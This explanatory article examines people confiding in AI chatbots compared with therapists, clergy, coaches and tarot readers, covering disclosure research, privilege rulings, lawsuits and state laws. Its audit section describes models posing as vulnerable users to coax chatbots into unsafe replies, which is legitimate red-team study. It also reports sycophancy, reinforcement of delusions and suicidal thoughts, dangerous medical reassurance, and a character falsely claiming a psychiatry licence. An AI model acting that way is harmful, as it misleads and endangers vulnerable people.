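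Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. In a journal version led by Gale Lucas, observers rated people who believed they were talking to software as more willing to disclose. USC, the team's university, announced that people had been more honest, but nobody checked their answers against any record. The experiment also had no ordinary human interviewer. It compared software with a stranger listening in, a poor stand-in for a therapist the client has chosen.

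Newer experiments suggest the opposite. *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that people disclosed more to a chatbot when the researchers introduced it as human. Participants also found it more supportive, though the differences were modest, according to *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025). *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found, in two randomised studies with 492 people, that AI partners created more closeness than human ones in emotional conversations, but only when they were labelled as human. The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* explains that the AI shared more personal feelings and experiences, which it had invented,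 and that participants revealed more in return.

Both sets of results could be right. Believing that no human is listening reduces the fear of judgment, while believing that a human is listening makes confiding feel like the start of a relationship. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the subject. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis in which people revealed more on computer forms than by other methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Someone hiding a drug habit may therefore gain more from confiding in a machine than someone who is tired of their job. However, *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites a comparison in which people chose much the same topics with a human, a humanoid robot and a voice-only agent.

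### Whether confiding helps

How comfortable people feel confiding in a chatbot can differ from how much they tell it, and telling it a lot does not necessarily make them feel better. *The Rise of AI Companions* used seven survey questions to measure users' comfort with confiding, and separately sorted donated messages by how much they revealed. Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, particularly among users who disclosed more. That may only mean that unhappy people have more to confide.

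A 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether confiding helps people less when they think they are talking to a chatbot. Participants talked online about either their feelings or plain facts with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person, but a person wrote all the replies. Talking about feelings did more good than talking about facts, and the benefit was equivalent whichever partner people thought they had. This suggests that people can benefit from confiding in what they believe is a machine, but the experiment can't show that a machine's own replies would provide the same benefit.

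In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues studied 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of the AI companions Character.AI and Replika had donated during the survey by Hwang and colleagues. Annotators marked each user's messages for 14 signs of emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They marked a harm only if it arose from the relationship with the AI, so a user's account of a painful divorce didn't count by itself.

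At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63% of the histories but only 10% of users' messages. Harm appeared in 12 histories. The most frequent sign was sharing one's private life, often alongside dependence, distress and sadness. One man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. Another user said confiding in an AI made her sad because she seemed to have nobody else.

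The published counts allow a rough comparison of the five commonest signs:

| Sign of overreliance | Times it appeared | Times it appeared alongside harm | Rate per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 26 | 4 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 27 | 6 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 21 | 10 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 25 | 14 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings | 87 | 20 | 23 |

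Disclosure was the most common of the five signs that Nguyen and colleagues marked in users' messages, and the least often accompanied by harm. Harm was far more common among users who let the chatbot decide whether their feelings were justified. These rates are approximate because one message can carry several signs. The method also counts dependence as both a sign and a harm, which builds in part of the link between the two. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that disclosing caused the harm. Five histories supplied 61% of the marked messages. Among users whose histories had usable dates, the typical history covered only a few hours, too short to show whether disclosure or dependence came first.

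### What each listener must keep secret

Confidentiality is a duty not to pass on what someone has said. Privilege is a separate legal right to keep it out of court. Both normally protect the clients of American therapists. Professional rules and health privacy law require the therapist to keep confidentiality, and the Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist-patient privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996. The duty of confidentiality has exceptions, mainly for serious danger to someone and child abuse.

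The privilege covering therapy notes belongs to the patient, so the therapist can't invoke it alone. In *Ian McLaughlin v. Lily Chin* (2025), a therapist refused to hand over his notes. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed that they were privileged but ordered him to produce them because the patient didn't object.

A Catholic priest must keep a sacramental confession secret whatever the danger, and faces excommunication for revealing it. American courts recognise a privilege for communications with clergy, though some states limit it in cases of child abuse. A chaplain's conversation outside confession usually qualifies for this privilege if the person was seeking spiritual advice in private.

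Coaches can offer much less confidentiality. The International Coaching Federation's code of ethics requires it, but the code binds only coaches who belong to the federation or hold its credentials, and a court can still make a coach testify. Tarot readers generally owe their clients only the confidentiality they have promised.

A chatbot company's main obligations come from its privacy policy and consumer law. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers health plans, clearinghouses and providers that bill electronically. *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026), published on an app maker's website, explains that this leaves out most consumer apps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of this gap. Its 2023 order against BetterHelp required the company to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' data with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising after promising to keep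 it private. BetterHelp's therapists are human and licensed, but their duty of confidentiality didn't protect what clients had typed into the company's sign-up questionnaire.

### What happens to the transcript

OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. But *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) reported that in May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered the company to keep all user queries. The order covered deleted chats and lasted until September. *AI privilege code may matter more than courts*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that the court also required OpenAI to produce millions of conversations with identifying details removed, most from users with no connection to the case. Even without names, people may be identifiable if they have described their town, their job and their husband's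 illness.

Companies also use conversations to train models. OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep chats for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they do not. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI to choose advertisements, though it excludes topics such as health and religion. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised not to show conversations to advertisers. State laws may go further. Utah, for example, bars companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling what users type.

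OpenAI also scans chats for signs of danger and passes some to human reviewers, who report imminent and credible threats to the police. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT for months that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty to charges that included stalking. Few people would want such a warning to go unread. But participants in the 2014 study who believed someone was listening were more afraid of judgment, so users who understood this system might well confide less.

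### Rulings on privilege

In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, ruled that financial executive Bradley Heppner's conversations with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged. Heppner had consulted Claude about his defence in a fraud investigation. The FBI found about 31 documents recording the exchanges when it searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) gives two main reasons for the decision. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply because the chats weren't confidential, and the separate protection for material prepared for litigation didn't apply because Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude.

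The same month, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan protected the ChatGPT records of Sohyon Warner, who was suing over employment discrimination. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) compares the two decisions. They conflict less than they seem to, because Warner was doing her own legal work and had no lawyer to direct her. A Texas court later held that privilege covered a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

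All three rulings concern legal preparation, so they are of little help to someone who has told a chatbot about an affair. Rakoff reasoned that privilege requires a trusting relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties and can be disciplined. A chatbot lacks that kind of accountability, so a user who claimed psychotherapist privilege would face the same objection.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that the law should protect AI conversations much as it protects those with doctors and lawyers. But in August 2026, OpenAI argued in a privacy suit that the plaintiff had agreed to terms allowing the company to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, considers a new legal privilege for AI conversations premature under current conditions.

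A broad privilege could hide evidence about the companies themselves. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the ChatGPT conversations of the 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI, which victims' families are suing, had asked the court to keep the conversations sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT.

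### One confession to five listeners

Suppose Dana, an American nurse, took painkillers from her ward twice last year and has since stopped. She tells somebody, and a year later the hospital sues her.

| Listener | Written record | Who might see or hear it | Could the hospital obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Short notes | Perhaps a supervisor; her insurer sees the diagnosis and dates | Usually not, unless Dana agrees or makes her mental health an issue |
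| Priest, in confession | None | Nobody | Usually not |
| Coach | Perhaps session notes | Her employer, if it pays and the contract allows | Yes |
| Tarot reader | Perhaps a booking and some texts | Anyone the reader tells | Yes |
| Chatbot company | Every word, with the time | Staff reviewers; anyone with her unlocked phone | Yes, from Dana and possibly from the company |

The hospital would have to know or guess that the conversation existed, and few chats reach a court. Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs in 12 cases over two years, though many more may have stayed out of the public record. OpenAI gave governments data from just over 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. A tarot reader is probably more likely to reveal what Dana said, for example by repeating it at dinner. But the tarot reader's memory will fade, and Dana could dispute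 it, whereas a chat transcript preserves her own words.

If someone says they are about to kill their manager, a therapist in many US states must or may warn others, while a Catholic priest who hears it in confession can't. A coach or tarot reader may call the police. OpenAI's policy is to report such threats, but it didn't tell the police when it banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account in June 2025, and Sam Altman later apologised for not doing so.

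Dana's secret is also safer with a tarot reader who takes no notes than with one who trains a digital double on transcripts of readings. The hospital's lawyers could ask for a transcript, which would preserve details the reader might otherwise forget.

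## Audits, lawsuits and reported harms

Written transcripts also let outsiders check how a chatbot behaves, which they can rarely do with a tarot reader or a priest. In an audit, researchers write to a chatbot as a troubled user might, then score its replies for harm.

### An audit with 30 invented users

For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues ran 810 such conversations with language models playing the users. They created 30 users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, agreement with a distorted belief or permission to do something risky. Each user talked three times to each of nine chatbots.

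Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the invented users, with instructions to stay in character and coax the chatbot into an unsafe reply. One of these users is depressed, has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy, and wants to hear that this is fine. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or sooner if the invented user judged that the chatbot had failed. Another Claude model then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including sycophancy, encouraging dependence and playing along with delusions. Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange separately.

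Excluding Sonnet 4.5, the paper's counts give a rough failure rate of 72%, with 518 of 720 conversations containing a reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour and was followed by more conversation. One figure caption gives 482 conversations, which would be 67%. Sonnet 4.5 produced two such conversations out of 90.

Newer models generally scored lower than older ones from the same company, though xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average of all nine. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest score possible, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the next lowest average, 3.02. Claude models played the users and gave the scores, which might have favoured Sonnet 4.5, but it still averaged only 1.9 when GPT-5 did both. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

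The researchers also asked 27 doctors to rate some of the exchanges. The doctors often disagreed about which replies were concerning. Their ratings correlated with each other's at .41 and with the software's at .49, so the software agreed with a doctor at least as well as two doctors agreed with each other. Only ten of the doctors gave their field, and none of those was a psychiatrist.

The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the University of Oxford warns against reading the 72% as the rate at which ordinary conversations go wrong. Oxford researchers led the work with University College London and the AI Security Institute. Chatbots scored much lower with simulated users who had no mental health problem. The researchers also used the models directly rather than through consumer apps, which may add safeguards or memories of earlier chats. The senior author works for Microsoft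 and the lead author is a paid consultant to it. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

### When reassurance makes things worse

Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues call the typical pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. In an invented example, a depressed user writes that she is exhausted and has cancelled dinner, and the chatbot replies that it's fine to rest. She mentions that she has skipped therapy, and it replies that she knows best what she needs. By the eighth message, it agrees that she should avoid people for a while. Each reply is kind, and people rating it on its own, as in most of the empathy experiments, would probably score it highly.

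A single factor accounted for 62% of the variation in the audit's 13 scores, and sycophancy, agreement with distorted beliefs and help with risky actions all rose with it. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people like to be told they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people too much. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

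The researchers tried to interrupt the loop by replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and letting the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the original conversation, a small improvement. Making the user's previous message calmer also made the chatbot's reply safer, which suggests that the chatbot was largely following the user's lead.

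Therapists learn when not to follow a client's lead, and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is the clearest case. Suppose a man drives home and becomes afraid that he has hit a cyclist. His wife tells him that he would have noticed, and he feels better for ten minutes before he has to ask again. A chatbot can answer him 40 times a night. A therapist using exposure and response prevention, the standard behavioural treatment, would agree with him beforehand not to answer, and would help him put up with the doubt until it fades.

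Yet users with OCD and users who wanted reassurance received the least concerning replies in the audit. Chatbots may handle these requests well, or ten exchanges may be too few to reveal a habit that builds up over weeks. Most tarot readers and life coaches have no training in withholding reassurance either, but their fees and patience limit how often a client can ask.

### Two families who sued

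The best-known lawsuits concern teenagers who died by suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died that February after months of intense conversations with the app's characters, including a *Game of Thrones* character with whom he had romantic exchanges. Garcia alleged that the app had made him dependent on it and that some of its characters had posed as therapists. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

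Character Technologies argued that its characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with the company and with Google, which she had also sued, on undisclosed terms. The ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view, and no jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

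The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They claim negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) sets out the product liability argument that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

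OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company also blamed his misuse of the product. The parents' account and OpenAI's figure could both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue the same conversation. A therapist whose patient had ignored the first few referrals would be expected to do something else, such as calling his parents.

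In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. The motion to consolidate describes eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Seven suits filed together in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

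By December 2026 the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. A separate federal case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is going ahead after Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

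### A pastor's blood clots and a bogus psychiatrist

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had felt for years that doctors were dismissing his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024 to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, it advised him to see a healthcare provider. By early 2025 it was drafting treatment plans for him, and its disclaimers became rarer as the conversations got longer.

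Winters alleges that ChatGPT told him his dizzy spells would not count as serious until he had eight to ten more, and that he should rest in a recliner until then. On 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". His doctors said his immobility had probably caused the clots.

Winters also alleges that ChatGPT used his faith to reassure him. Bucar (2026), in *Can an AI pastor be a true spiritual guide?*, notes his allegation that it described pushing through a dizzy spell as a form of worship, in the kind of language he used with his congregation. The drift from sensible caution to confident reassurance resembles the loop in the audit, although his lawyers chose which of several hundred messages to quote.

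Bucar contrasts Winters with Justin Lester, a California pastor who trained a chatbot on nearly two million words of his own sermons, books and messages. Lester instructed it to direct people to medical help in a crisis, and he reads its transcripts every morning, so his congregation has a person to complain to and he might notice a worrying conversation within a day.

OpenAI responded to Winters by pointing to its terms of service, which state that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. His lawyers claim product liability, negligence and unfair competition, and they rely on a rule that lets a court presume carelessness when a company has broken a safety law. The safety laws they cite are California's ban on practising medicine without a licence and a newer ban on AI that implies its advice comes from a licensed professional. The newer law took effect in January 2026, almost six months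 after the embolism, so Winters will presumably have to rely on the older one.

Another family has alleged unlicensed practice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania asked its Commonwealth Court to stop Character Technologies' chatbots from practising medicine without a licence. A state investigator had searched the app for psychiatry and found a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, which claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania. The company replied that it tells users the characters are fictional and not to rely on them for professional advice. Pennsylvania's claim concerns the false credentials, so the state does not need to show that the character harmed a patient.

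Attorneys general from eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate complaints with long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over social media.

### Why the claims aren't for malpractice

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that a professional took them on and then fell below the standards of the profession. A chatbot belongs to no profession, and its maker denies treating anyone, so lawyers use other claims:

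| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | A professional treated the client below the profession's standard | There is no professional |
| Strict product liability | A defective design or a missing warning caused the harm, even if the company was careful | A court may regard a conversation as a service or as speech |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care | Courts have not settled what reasonable care requires |
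| Consumer protection | The company misled customers or treated them unfairly | It often leads to penalties or court orders, not compensation for an injury |
| Wrongful death | Another wrong, such as negligence, caused the death | A prior illness may have caused it |

In a malpractice case, a therapist's bad advice can itself be the wrongful act, but under product liability Winters's lawyers have to trace the advice to a design decision, such as releasing GPT-4o before enough testing or favouring engagement over safety. Such a case is harder to explain to a jury, but it may force the company to hand over its test results and internal emails. A finding about the design could also help many other users.

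Unlicensed human advisers have fewer legal duties in the United States. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 1979 after counselling by pastors at his church, and his parents sued for clergy malpractice. In 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled that counsellors who aren't therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. If the Raines win, a chatbot company in California could have a greater legal duty to a suicidal teenager than the teenager's pastor has.

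### Harm by human advisers

Leila Turner-Scott, who is suing OpenAI over her son's overdose, said, "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI replied that her son had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT does not replace medical care. Human advisers sometimes go to prison, but usually for fraud, abuse or reckless conduct rather than for their advice.

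In 2013 a Florida jury convicted the fortune-teller Rose Marks of fraud. She had taken millions of dollars from clients, most of it from the novelist Jude Deveraux, and a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison. The self-help speaker James Arthur Ray went to prison after three people died in 2009 in an overheated sweat lodge at his Arizona retreat, which cost clients thousands of dollars. Jodi Hildebrandt, a Utah life coach with a counselling licence, pleaded guilty to aggravated child abuse in 2023.

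Nobody punished the celebrity psychic Sylvia Browne for telling the mother of Amanda Berry, a missing teenager, on television in 2004 that her daughter was dead. The mother died two years later, and Berry escaped from her kidnapper in 2013.

Rates are available for some harms involving human practitioners. Researchers at John Jay College in New York found that 4,392 Catholic clergy in the United States, about 4% of those who served between 1950 and 2002, had faced allegations of sexually abusing minors. In a survey led by the psychiatrist Mike Crawford of more than 14,000 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales, about 5% reported lasting bad effects. Some of them might have got worse without treatment, as some people in the AI Security Institute's advice trial got worse after only talking about a hobby.

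These figures don't show that human advisers are more dangerous than chatbots, because nobody has a comparable rate for chatbots. The types of harm also differ. A chatbot can't physically abuse a child, but a fault in one can affect millions of people in the same week, while Marks needed years to win her clients' trust and take their money.

### What a single case can prove

A transcript can show that a harm is possible and how it developed. In Winters's case, a reader can see the disclaimers disappear and find where the advice became dangerous, so engineers know what to test. A patient's memory of a bad therapist is seldom that detailed.

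Lawsuits can't show how common the harm is. Roughly nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would die by suicide within a year even if it had no effect on them. If it prevented 2% of those deaths and caused an additional 1%, it would save about 1,440 people and kill about 720, and only the families of the 720 would have a reason to sue. If the percentages were reversed, there would be more potential lawsuits, but most bereaved families never sue, so the number of cases filed could be the same.

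A case also cannot show that a human would have prevented the death. A 2002 review led by the psychologist Jason Luoma found that about one in five people who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional in the month before. A doctor who examined Winters's groin might have found the clot, but Winters had gone to ChatGPT partly because doctors had not helped him.

Controlled trials can compare outcomes between people who use a chatbot and people who don't, but they are too small to detect rare, serious harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,302 users, the number of participants in the AI Security Institute's trial, would have about a 79% chance of including no such case.

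## Licences, professional duties and laws on AI therapy

What happens after a rare but serious harm depends on who gave the advice. Suppose Marta takes lithium to keep her bipolar disorder stable. After two years of feeling well, she asks an adviser whether she still needs it. The adviser tells her she has healed and should trust her body. She stops taking the lithium, becomes manic within two months, spends $30,000 of her savings and needs three weeks in hospital.

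### One mistake by five advisers

If the adviser was an American psychotherapist, Marta can complain to the state licensing board for free. Most therapists can't prescribe, so the board would probably conclude that this one had acted outside their competence. It can order supervision, suspend the licence or revoke it, but it can't compensate her. She would have to sue for malpractice to get damages. An expert witness would need to testify that a competent therapist would have sent her back to her doctor, and she would have to show that stopping the lithium caused the mania. If she won, the therapist's insurer would pay, and policies commonly cover up to $1 million a claim.

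In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Most other states have since adopted some version of this rule.

A coach who gave Marta the same advice might lose any International Coaching Federation credential they held, but could keep seeing clients. Marta could sue for negligence, but coaching has no agreed standard of care for a court to apply, and the coach might be uninsured. A prosecutor might also consider a charge of practising medicine without a licence.

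The consequences for a pastor depend on the church. A Catholic bishop can remove a priest from ministry, while the pastor of an independent congregation may answer only to its members. American courts have generally refused to recognise claims of clergy malpractice, as California's did in the Nally case, partly because a judge would have to decide what a competent pastor of that faith would have said. Hospital chaplains are easier to hold responsible because they have an employer.

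Tarot readers' "for entertainment" notices have a legal purpose. In New York, it is a misdemeanour to charge for telling fortunes, or for giving personal advice using claimed occult powers, unless this is part of a show solely for entertainment. The notice helps a reader fit that exception. It also makes it harder for Marta to argue that she reasonably relied on the cards for medical advice. If the reader had made false claims, she might recover the price of the reading under consumer law, but probably not the cost of her hospital stay. The notice doesn't protect a reader who commits fraud.

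OpenAI's terms of service disclaim professional advice, send most disputes with American consumers to arbitration, and limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit is $240, less than 1% of what Marta spent. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such limits after a serious injury, and the families now suing OpenAI are relying on claims that its terms may not be able to block.

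| Adviser | Who can stop them advising | Who might pay compensation | Legal duty when a client is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | State licensing board | Malpractice insurer | Yes, in most states |
| Coach | Only a court | The coach, who may be uninsured | Generally none |
| Pastor | The denomination, if there is one | The church or its insurer, if a court allows the claim | Limited, though many states require reports of child abuse |
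| Tarot reader | Only a court | The reader, often just a refund | Generally none |
| Chatbot company | A court, or a regulator in some states | The company, if a court sets its terms aside | A crisis protocol for companion chatbots, in some states |

Coaching and tarot reading had gaps in accountability long before chatbots. A client who leaves a coach or tarot reader for ChatGPT may even be more likely to collect damages if a lawsuit succeeds, because OpenAI has the money to pay. Therapy clients have more protection to lose, though not everywhere. In Britain anyone may call themselves a psychotherapist or counsellor, since the law protects only some titles, such as clinical psychologist. British therapists who belong to a professional body answer to that body, much as accredited coaches do.

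Professional codes cover practitioners who use AI, but not the AI's maker. Under the American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI, psychologists should tell patients about the tools they use and remain responsible for clinical decisions. A licensing board would therefore treat a chatbot's advice about lithium as the therapist's own if the therapist passed it on, but no code would apply if the patient asked the chatbot at home. The International Coaching Federation has published standards for AI coaching systems, but developers are free to ignore them.

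### Three kinds of state law

Since 2025, American states have begun to regulate AI therapy directly. The strictest approach reserves therapy for licensed people. Illinois Public Act 104-0054, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with the client's written consent, tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or make independent treatment decisions. Rhode Island's S 2197 takes the same approach.

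A second approach is to restrict claims about what an AI system is or can do. Tennessee's SB 1580 bars companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one. Nevada's AB 406 also bans such claims, including those made by the chatbot itself, and bars companies from offering software specifically programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it.

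Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a person first uses it, again if they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The company may not use what people type to choose advertisements for them. The company gains a legal defence against some claims if it files a written policy with the state explaining, among other things, how licensed therapists helped develop the chatbot and how the company tests it.

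An app that sells conversations with an "AI therapist" therefore could not operate in Illinois without changes. In Tennessee the company could probably keep the software if it dropped the word "therapist". In Utah it could keep both if it met the state's conditions.

| Law | Maximum penalty per violation | What a company can still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 | $10,000 | Software that supports a licensed therapist, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy |
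| Nevada AB 406 | $15,000 | Self-help tools that don't claim or set out to provide professional care |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | $5,000 | Any chatbot that it doesn't present as a clinician |
| Utah HB 452 | $2,500 | A mental health chatbot that meets the rules on disclosure, data and advertising |

These differences help explain why published counts disagree. In *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, for Becker's Hospital Review, Ruder (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. In *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, Moen (2026) counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, leaving out Colorado and Maine but including Utah. Utah doesn't ban therapy chatbots, so it doesn't belong on a list of bans. Tennessee arguably doesn't either, because its law restricts only what companies claim.

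Colorado and Maine are probably missing for a different reason. Moen included only laws he could read on an official site, and a law can fit more than one category. Colorado, for instance, has a separate law on companion chatbots.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Companion-chatbot laws apply to how a chatbot behaves, whether or not anyone calls it therapy. Twelve states had passed one by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, protect minors and have a procedure for users in crisis. They also commonly forbid chatbots to pass as licensed professionals.

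California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion-chatbot companies to publish a protocol for users who mention suicide. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Of the five kinds of adviser, only therapists and companion-chatbot companies have a specific legal duty in California to prepare for a suicidal client.

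States are quickly adding to these laws. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), it also lets a harmed child, or a parent acting for the child, sue the company. None of the other AI and privacy bills the law firm reviewed from that session gave individuals this right. In October, New York adopted tighter limits on how companion chatbots may behave with children, according to Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

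How much these laws achieve will depend on which products they define as covered. People who seek emotional support from AI mostly use general-purpose assistants, so a law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss most of this use. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to get rules written to exempt some of their key products.

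### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed a stricter therapy bill, SB 903 by State Senator Steve Padilla, by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the final Senate vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

The enrolled text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) barred anyone from offering psychotherapy through a companion chatbot or claiming that one was a therapist. In therapy services, a licensed professional had to approve any AI diagnosis, treatment plan, reading of emotions or judgement about who needed care. AI could hold therapeutic conversations with patients without that approval only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised the tool for that use and it complied with health privacy law. Few developers would find that exception useful, given that Woebot's founder blamed the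 app's closure on the cost of FDA authorisation.

The bill also made professionals who chose an AI tool responsible for using it appropriately. If an employer effectively required the tool and the fault was outside the professional's control, the board couldn't discipline the professional, and the employer had its own duty to deploy the tool lawfully.

Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional approve routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He invited lawmakers to keep working on the issue. The bill did let software give a patient a standard depression questionnaire, add up the answers and send a clinician the total, say 17 out of 27. But a clinician had to agree before the software could tell the patient that 17 suggests fairly severe depression or move them up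 the queue. If a clinic received 200 questionnaires a day and each took three minutes to check, checking them would take clinicians ten hours.

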